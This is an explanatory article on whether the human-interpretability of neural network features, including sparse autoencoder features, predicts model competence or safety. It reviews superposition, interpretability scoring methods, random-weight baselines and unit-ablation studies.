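# Does the human-interpretability of internal features predict a model's competence or safety?

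## What is an interpretable feature, and why might it say something about a model?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through layers of units. A unit is a neuron or, in the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a channel, which applies one small filter at every position of the image. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and puts the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit many examples, and nobody decides in advance what each unit will respond to.

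People who inspect trained networks find units that respond to things they can name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts how researchers in the mid-2010s examined the neurons of early language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. Later interest in such findings comes partly from concern about safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the hope of compiling a complete, readable list of a model's features and using it to tell that the model will not deceive anyone. People could draw that conclusion from the list only if the model also relied on the listed features, and in the way their descriptions suggest.

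### Features, units and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. It is interpretable when a person, or a model standing in for one, can say what activates it and predict when it will be active. Barez and colleagues include interpretability in the definition, using "feature" for the representation of a human-interpretable concept, although they allow that networks may also hold concepts for which people have no words. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) doubted a definition of this kind because AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands, and this should count as a feature too. A definition that admits only interpretable features would also make it impossible to compare them with uninterpretable ones.

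The activations of a layer with 500 units form a list of 500 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A feature may lie along the axis of a single unit or along a direction that combines many units in fixed proportions. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves in that direction. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to encode words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Some features have a more complicated shape, and Barez and colleagues regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation.

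A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In 2017, Olah and colleagues examined an image classifier with a unit that seemed to respond to cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions.

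Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate superposition with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Suppose a layer has two units and must hold three features: red, green and blue. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−½, √3/2) and blue (−½, −√3/2), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a colour back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that colour's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

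| Colours present, each at strength 1 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Red, green, blue as read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one colour is present, the readout recovers it exactly, because the other two read as −½ and the ReLU sets them to zero. When red and green are both present, each is recovered at half strength. All three together cancel out, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no readout method could then distinguish all three colours from none. Both units are polysemantic. Unit 2, for example, rises with green and falls with blue.

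The arrangement is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

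However, polysemantic units do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles, each aligned with one unit's axis. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, although the features remain at right angles and no information is lost. Elhage and colleagues note that if no later step acts on a layer's units individually, one can transform the activations and build the reverse transformation into the weights that follow without changing the model's outputs. The units might be easy to interpret before the change and impossible to interpret afterwards. In such layers, the interpretability of single units therefore cannot by itself determine how competent the network is.

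### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

If features overlap, reading units one at a time is the wrong method. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to separate what superposition has mixed. It rewrites the activations *h* at one place in the model as a sum:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and the *n* directions together form a dictionary, usually several times larger than the number of units. Each *z* is a non-negative number that gives the strength of one feature in the current input. The SAE computes the *z*'s from *h* with a layer of weights and, in the standard version, a ReLU. Training minimizes the squared difference between *h* and the sum, plus the total of the *z*'s multiplied by a constant that sets how much sparsity counts. The second term makes nearly all the *z*'s zero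 on any given input, so a person can examine a few dozen features instead of thousands to learn what the model represents there.

In the colour example, an ideal SAE would find the three directions using only the pairs of numbers from units 1 and 2. In an early test on a real model, an SAE represented the activity of a 512-neuron layer with more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Researchers then describe each direction, typically after collecting the inputs that activate it most, and score how well the description predicts its activity. This step has its own difficulties.

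An SAE estimates the model's features. Barez and colleagues warn that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition to undo, and that many of the features may have no causal effect on the model's output.

### Three claims

The claim that interpretable features matter can mean three things. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reports research relevant to each.

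The within-model claim is that interpretable features contribute more to a network's output than its other features do. Researchers test this by ablation, in which they remove a unit or feature, usually by fixing its activity at zero or at its mean, and see what changes. They can also add a feature's direction to the activations, which is called steering. When Zhou and colleagues removed units from image classifiers in 2018, performance on a class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. These drops support the claim only if removing uninterpretable units causes smaller ones.

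The between-model claim is that networks with more interpretable features are more competent, more robust or safer. Competence is performance on the task, with either familiar or new kinds of data. Robustness is how well that performance holds up when inputs are noisy, corrupted or altered by an attacker. Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that deeper and wider image networks had more units that matched human-labelled concepts. Size may also improve accuracy, which would make it a confounder, a factor that affects both interpretability and the outcome and so makes them correlate.

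The intervention claim is that making a network more interpretable changes how well or how safely it works, for better or worse. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that raised or lowered class selectivity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of inputs than to all others. Performance fell when they raised selectivity and could improve when they lowered it. Selectivity is a rough substitute for interpretability, since a unit may single out one class by a texture that nobody could describe.

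Any of these claims can hold without the others. For example, one network of 100 units might have ten interpretable units and label 95% of images correctly, while another of the same size has thirty and labels 85% correctly. If removing the interpretable units ruins the output of both networks, and removing the others barely changes it, then the within-model claim is true of both but the between-model claim is false. Alternatively, large networks might be more accurate than small ones and have more interpretable units, even though removing those units has no effect. The between-model claim would then be true and the within-model claim false, and training a small network to have more interpretable units would not improve it. The intervention claim can also hold independently, because a training term that rewards interpretability may lower accuracy simply by competing with the task. That could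 happen whether or not the other two claims are true of normally trained networks.

### Why competence might bring interpretable features

The main argument for a link is that a competent model must find the real structure of the world, and people have names for much of that structure. The model's features should therefore often be ones that people can name.

In support of the first premise, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer possible representations to learn. They compared 78 vision models by checking which images each model placed nearest to one another. Models that solved more of a set of standard tasks agreed more about which images belonged close together.

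Part of that convergence comes from how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that wider layers raise many similarity scores even between unrelated representations, and that deeper networks raise scores by offering more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. After they corrected for these effects, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained, which is mainly what Huh and colleagues had measured. Architecture also accounts for some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of similarity.

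A theorem gives a stronger argument for the first premise. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that pursues goals of up to *n* steps in a finite environment and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate how the environment responds to each action. If the true probability of a response is *P*, the estimate is off by at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). When *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. The bound is tighter for better agents and longer goals. The choices of agents that pursue only immediate results give no useful estimate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the estimate is less accurate.

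None of this establishes the second premise. In Richens's theorem, an outside algorithm extracts the agent's world model by giving the agent goals and recording what it does. The theorem places no condition on units or directions, so an agent could satisfy it with internals that no one can read. Similarly, models that agree about neighbours could all share features that no one has a word for.

### Why it might not

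The main reason for doubt is that a pattern can be useful for prediction without matching any human concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It could use shape, laces or pleats, but it could also use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people never use to recognize them, or a background that happens to recur in the data. He draws on 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers learn patterns like this texture and that these patterns remain predictive on new images. Such patterns help explain why a little noise that people can't see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

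Two networks can produce almost the same output with very different internals. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so every unit's activity can be displayed as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Its units show the skull's symmetry from early on and separate the eyes, nose and mouth, and changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth while the rest stays a skull. The researchers trained the other network by ordinary gradient descent to copy the first one's output. It copies the skull almost perfectly, but its units form a disorderly patchwork in which symmetry appears only at the last layer. In this toy case, the networks differ in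 interpretability but perform almost equally well on the task. The comparison doesn't settle whether interpretability is related to other kinds of competence, and Kumar and colleagues expect the difference in internals to matter once a network has to generalise or go on learning.

A network that tracks many sparse properties performs better if it lets them share units, but this sharing makes individual units harder to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may still recover the features as directions in activation space. The balance between the pressures for and against interpretable units may shift as models improve, and in one proposed curve, interpretability falls, rises and falls again as capability grows.

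### Freiesleben's argument

Freiesleben puts the dispute in philosophical terms by describing an argument he finds common in machine learning. Networks now perform tasks that once only people could perform, and people rely on concepts for these tasks, so the argument concludes that networks must have developed the same concepts and that those concepts sit in particular parts of the network. The sweater example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, since there are several ways to succeed at a task and only some of them use human concepts.

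He defines his terms to make the rest testable. A concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A part of a model represents a concept if the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and if removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions (its functional role). For example, a unit for addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at sums it could do before.

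On this basis he finds solid evidence that networks work well and mixed evidence that they learn human concepts. Parts of a network trained for one task often help with another, which would be strange if they had picked up only accidental cues, and shifting an image classifier's activations along a direction for red affects whether it recognises a fire engine. The panda is evidence against networks learning human concepts. He finds the evidence that single units store concepts very weak. Bau and colleagues compared the image regions that activate a unit with the regions that people had labelled. The best examples they show overlapped by about 30%, and they accepted anything above 4% as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane".

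Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 units would probably do little harm, because removing units had little effect in other experiments. This inference is shaky if units can stand in for one another, since removing any one of them could then do little harm even if removing all of them would do a lot. His conclusion also doesn't rule out human concepts spread over many units, which SAEs are used to find.

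His two conditions apply to directions as well as units. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features more finely, on six levels. The lowest level is that the activations carry some information about a feature. Higher levels include recovering the feature's direction and showing that intervening on it changes behaviour. The highest is an account that correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. A description in words may predict a feature's activity almost perfectly, and so satisfy coactivation, even if the network doesn't use the feature.

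## How is interpretability scored, and can an untrained network pass the test?

Most interpretability scores test only Freiesleben's coactivation condition. A person or a judging model uses examples or a description of a feature to predict its activity on new inputs. Researchers mostly use examples for image networks and descriptions for language models.

### Choosing between two images

Borowski and colleagues introduced the standard test for image networks in 2021. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then sees two new images, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and chooses the one that activates the unit more. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time. Participants don't have to describe what activates the unit. They can look for something that the strongly activating images share, such as fur or stripes,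 or rule out the new image that resembles the weakly activating ones.

An earlier study spent at least $12,000 on human participants to score 767 units from nine models. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers tuned to human judgements. From ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, they took the 200 images that activated each unit most and the 200 that activated it least. They used the 180 most extreme images at each end as examples and the other 20 at each end as new images, which gave 20 trials per unit.

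In each trial, let q⁺ be the new image that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the one that activates it weakly, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the two sets of examples. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is then:

Δ(q) = (average similarity of q to E⁺) − (average similarity of q to E⁻)

p = σ(α × [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

MIS = average of p over the 20 trials

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so p can stand for the probability of choosing correctly. This probability is above 0.5 whenever q⁺ leans towards the strongly activating examples more than q⁻ does. The constant α sets how confident the choice is. The researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that people had already scored and report a value of 0.16. The calculation presumably divides by this value rather than multiplying by it. DreamSim's similarities cannot exceed 1, so multiplying would keep every score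 below 0.66, but some units score 0.99.

For example, suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating examples and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40. The two Δ's are 0.30 and −0.05, which differ by 0.35. Dividing this difference by 0.16 gives about 2.2, so p is 0.90.

Across single units, the MIS correlates with human scores at 0.80. Each human score rests on about 30 answers, and a simulation of the resulting noise put the highest achievable correlation at about 0.82. Across model averages, the correlation is 0.98, but averaging hides errors about individual units. An older similarity measure also reached 0.98 across models, even though it reached only about 0.5 across units.

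A better test was to predict human scores in advance. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 236 people and, from the units nobody had yet tested in each of two networks, picked the 42 with the highest predicted scores and the 42 with the lowest. Participants did best on the units with high predicted scores, worst on those with low ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. The researchers then scored 835 vision models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be less interpretable.

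ResNet-50, a common image classifier, scored above chance on interpretability even before any training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Random weights can easily make a unit respond more strongly to blue images than to orange ones, and people can easily match colours. These units are interpretable in the sense that people can predict their responses, although the network has learned nothing.

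### Testing a description

For a language model, the usual procedure starts with passages that activate a feature. A second language model reads them, with the activating tokens (words or pieces of words) highlighted, and writes a short description. A judging model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity in other passages. There are three common ways to test those predictions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two of them, detection and fuzzing, as alternatives to simulation that need less compute. The last column gives the correlation between each method's scores and human scores in that paper.

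| Test | What the judge predicts | Score from guessing | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly each token activates the feature | 0 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Which passages activate the feature | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the highlighted tokens are the activating ones | 0.5 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.8 can be good in one paper and mediocre in another, because papers use different metrics and different mixes of examples. Simulation scores are the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Detection and fuzzing scores are often the probability that the judge ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Others are simple accuracy, which depends on the mix of examples. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), the judge sees four activating passages and ten random ones, so a judge that always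 answered "not active" would be right 71% of the time. With equal numbers of each, it would be right 50% of the time.

Interpretability scores can vary widely between models that predict text equally well. On a test where chance is 0.5, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.866 for the neurons of a language model designed to keep few neurons active, and 0.605 for those of an equally accurate ordinary model.

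An interpretable feature can score low because the model describing it wrote a bad description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested features without using descriptions. Evaluators saw five passages, four that activated a feature and one that didn't, and had to pick the one that didn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers, acting as the human evaluators, averaged 65% on 56 features from a small language model. A language model doing the same task mostly scored a little lower, and its scores across the features correlated with theirs at 0.85. This is reassuring about using models as judges, because it suggests that the model wasn't finding patterns too obscure for people.

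Scores also depend on choices in the scoring procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two language models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between features that persisted across these changes. A share of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, and a share near 0 would mean that a feature's score under one version of the procedure barely predicted its score under another.

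When the researchers changed only the random draw of example passages, the share for the smaller model was 0.18 for detection and about zero for simulation. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing had a higher share across draws, 0.35, but only 0.24 when the researchers just reworded the descriptions, even though it had agreed best with people in the earlier comparison.

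Average scores were much steadier, with the mean detection score ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. The between-model claim depends only on averages, so instability in individual features' scores doesn't necessarily undermine it. The within-model claim depends on knowing which features are interpretable, and a single draw doesn't reliably identify them.

### Untrained language models

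If interpretability comes from what a network has learned, a network with random weights should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

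- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, so that "dog" never looked the same twice

The random versions had fuzzing scores close to the trained model's, and in the largest model the results overlapped. The control scored near chance, so the random networks did not pass merely because the judge approved every description.

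The control suggests an explanation. A random network still receives the same embedding each time a token appears, and random weights do not erase the difference between tokens. Suppose the input x to a layer is a sum of feature directions d with strengths z, like the sum that an SAE computes. Multiplying it by any matrix of weights W gives:

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + zₙ(Wdₙ)

Although the directions have changed, the strengths are the same, so an SAE may still be able to separate them. Functions between layers, such as the ReLU, complicate this, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a ReLU preserved the structure and perhaps made it sparser.

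Individual features fit this account. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to "papers", whether the text is about sandpaper, student essays or vehicle documents. Its description mentions the word "papers" and so predicts its activity well. Another feature, in a version with random weights, responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model plausibly but wrongly labeled it a feature for people or entities with authority over something.

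To separate such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature's entropy is 0 if it responds only to "papers" and 2 if it responds equally to four tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random versions, it was lower and did not rise in this way.

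Entropy can't replace an interpretability score, since the control had high entropy throughout even though its features made no sense. Using the two together is more informative. In the random versions of the largest model, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description tended to work. The trained model, however, also had features that responded to many tokens and still had good descriptions.

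### Tests that do tell the networks apart

Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison using Pythia-1B before and after training. They used detection instead of fuzzing, and the trained model's features scored slightly higher. Their lead was much larger in tests that used concepts labelled by people. In one, the researchers found the single feature that best separated, for example, biographies of nurses from other biographies, and used only that feature to classify new texts. In another, they took a classifier that had confused profession with gender and tried to correct it by removing a few features related to gender. In both tests, the untrained model's features did about as well as its raw activations, or worse.

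Some of this gap exists before any SAE is involved. A classifier that can use all the activations is right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the untrained one. Much of the information about a text's topic or language therefore survives even in an untrained network.

Heap and colleagues cite two other studies in which training made a clear difference. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. This is compatible with the Pythia results, in which random versions of the smallest model scored relatively poorly and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as model size increased. A 2024 study of networks trained on chess games found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from them than from random networks.

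Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts tend to be rare and line up with meaning. "Serendipitous" is a rare concept with its own word, so a feature for that word looks like a feature for the concept. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare, and no single move identifies it, so a network has to combine information about several pieces to represent it. If this is right, an untrained network scores well when its inputs are already divided into things people have names for. A high description score then shows that the activations preserve those things, but not whether the network has computed anything from them.

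### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the features' directions. In their most successful version, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) throughout training. Its features had an average description score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

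This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems from the two numbers. A description score depends on when a feature is active, which is controlled by the encoder, and the encoder was trained. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The partly constrained SAE's directions were also not purely random, because the constraint left them plenty of room to learn. Two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. On a test that edits facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French, the partly constrained SAE scored 0.73 and the normal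 one 0.72. An SAE with completely fixed random directions scored about 0.56.

The near-tie in description scores still matters for anyone who wants to use the features. Ablation and steering act through the decoder's directions, and a description score provides very little information about those directions, so a separate test is needed to show whether steering has the described effect.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 71%, meaning that their mean squared error was about 29% of the data's variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 43%.

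When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. Good reconstruction can therefore occur with almost entirely wrong features, depending on the design. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real text. In a real language model, TopK showed no comparable advantage over versions of itself with random parts.

### What the strongest activations hide

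Both main procedures rely heavily on the inputs that activate a feature most or least. The two-choice test uses 400 images per unit, or about 0.03% of ImageNet. A unit that responds to dogs at full strength and to a mix of unrelated things at half strength could get a perfect score.

The examples that most activate a neuron also depend on the dataset they come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences in one dataset shared a clear pattern, which would normally lead a researcher to conclude that the neuron detects it. The top sentences in another dataset showed a different pattern. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports that neurons in this work showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns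 across four datasets.

The original paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of English sentences in each dataset. A neuron may follow a direction that no dataset covers well, and the sentences furthest along that direction will then share whatever is typical of their dataset. The researchers advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. According to the survey, some directions in BERT did keep a consistent meaning across datasets.

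Weaker activations are harder to interpret but still carry some meaning. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, accuracy was up to 20% higher for passages in the top tenth of a feature's activity than for those in the bottom tenth, but even the bottom tenth was well above chance. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When four came from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth, a language model found the odd one out 51% of the time. It should have found it only about 20% of the time if most features just indicated whether one concept was present. A description based on the strongest examples can therefore miss part of what a feature responds to.

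Feature visualisation relies even more on extremes, because researchers generate an image by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to increase a unit's activation, rather than searching for existing images that activate it strongly. The result may look unlike any photograph, so it may not show how the unit responds to ordinary images. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questions the reliability of these pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues used real images for their main results because people find them more helpful than generated ones.

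The negative examples can also make a test too easy. Suppose a feature responds to French restaurants and the description says "France". Random passages seldom mention France, so the description will look accurate even though it is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses negative examples that are similar in meaning to the positive ones but do not activate the feature. For each of 50 features, three people used the description to choose between an activating passage and a similar inactive one. With the best method's descriptions, they chose correctly 43.67 times on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. A score based on random negatives can't show which descriptions would pass this harder test.

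### What a score needs before it can predict anything about a model

An unstable score makes real correlations look weaker. If a score's reliability is r, meaning the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between features, then a true correlation of ρ with a perfectly measured outcome will appear as about ρ√r. For detection, van der Ben and colleagues found a reliability of 0.18 across random draws in the smaller model. Even a perfect correlation between a feature's interpretability and its importance would then appear as about 0.42. Averaging ten draws would raise the reliability to about 0.69 and the highest observable correlation to 0.83. A weak correlation based on a single draw is therefore poor evidence against the within-model claim.

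Averaging does not make scores comparable between models of different sizes. In the Pythia experiments, fuzzing scores rose with model size in the randomised versions as well as the trained ones, so a large model could outscore a small one without having learned more interpretable features. Comparing each model with its own randomised version would help. Suppose a large model scores 0.85 when trained and 0.80 when randomised, while a small one scores 0.75 and 0.65. The large model scores higher, but training raised its score by only 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the small model.

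A score should also reflect how much an explanation helps, since people can often guess some of a model's behaviour without one. Barez and colleagues recommend asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation, and comparing their accuracy. They also recommend asking people to look for the cause of a model's errors and propose fixes. These tasks are closer to what a safety auditor needs than predicting the activity of one feature, but they cost more and the results depend on who takes part.

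The most demanding test replaces the real feature activations inside a model with the activations that people or judging models predict from the features' descriptions. If the predictions were very accurate, the model would perform almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

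## Does a network depend more on its interpretable units?

To test the within-model claim, researchers have to rank units by interpretability before removing them. Most early experiments on image classifiers did this using class selectivity, which a computer can calculate without anyone looking at the images.

### The selectivity index

A unit's class selectivity is:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

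Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. If a unit's activation averages 3 on images of dogs and 0.5 on everything else, its selectivity is (3 − 0.5)/(3 + 0.5), or about 0.71.

Selectivity captures only one narrow kind of interpretability. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A unit that averages 1 on every animal class and 0 on every vehicle class is an obvious animal detector. But its selectivity is only 0.29, because five of the nine remaining classes are also animals, which makes μ_rest 5/9. A unit that detects vertical edges would probably score even lower.

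The index also doesn't measure how strongly a unit responds. A unit that averages 0.002 on dogs and 0 on everything else has a selectivity of 1, although removing it would usually change very little.

### Memorisation and reliance on single units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied three kinds of image classifier: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They set units to zero one after another, in random order, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell.

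They first compared networks that had learned real patterns with networks that had memorised their training data. To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". All the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on their training data, but those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as the researchers removed units. The researchers attribute this to memorisation using more of a network's capacity, which makes a random removal more likely to hit something the network needs. Adding noise to all units at once had a similar effect, which suggests that the difference isn't specific to the axes of single units.

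Networks trained on correct labels also differed in how well they withstood ablation. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. The 200 networks fell into clusters, possibly because of a quirk in the training procedure, but the relationship also appeared within clusters. In another set of 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

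The results so far concern reliance on any single unit, interpretable or not. The researchers then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with how much its removal increased the network's error on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to importance. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than unselective ones.

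Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, lowered selectivity and made networks more robust to ablation. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful. But batch normalisation also changes training in other ways, and they noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for other features.

### Damage to particular classes

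Removing a single unit can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on particular classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a network that recognised 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

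Which of two units matters more can depend on how we measure the damage from removing them. Suppose a network has 100 equally common classes, and removing one unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on a single class, while removing another lowers it by 1 point on every class. Removing the first does more damage to the worst-hit class, but removing the second lowers overall accuracy five times as much. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as in the earlier study, but more damage to the worst-hit class.

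Morcos and two colleagues replied in a review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018). They put the correlation between selectivity and damage to the worst-hit class at only about 0.22 in magnitude, since some highly selective units were critical for a class but many were unimportant. Also, the largest of 365 per-class drops will often be sizeable by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random directions, each a mixture of many units. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing actual units.

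They also tested how much each unit overlapped with human-labelled image regions, a measure that Bau and colleagues had taken in 2017 and that is closer to interpretability than class selectivity is. Greater overlap went with greater damage to the worst-hit class, though less strongly than selectivity did. The overlaps were more useful for predicting which class would be hit worst. A simple classifier trained on the units of three networks identified that class for 39% of the units in two others, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. A classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class did about equally well. Knowing what a unit responds to therefore helps considerably in predicting which class will be damaged most, though it is a poor guide to how much accuracy the network will lose overall.

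*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found units that mattered for most classes, units that mattered only for a few, and units whose removal made no difference.

### Differences between layers

Pooling units from several layers can also hide a relationship. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained dozens of small networks on each of three image collections. They ranked neurons by how much information their activity carried about the class and by a measure of class selectivity. Because removing a single neuron often had a negligible effect, they removed neurons cumulatively from the top or bottom of each ranking.

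When all the neurons in a digit network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. When the neurons were ranked within each layer instead, the result mostly reversed, and removing the most informative or selective neurons tended to do the most damage.

This happens because neurons in the first layer detect general patterns that later layers depend on but that individually carry little information about the class. Neurons in the second layer are more informative, but many duplicate one another. A ranking of the whole network therefore puts the indispensable first layer near the bottom. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

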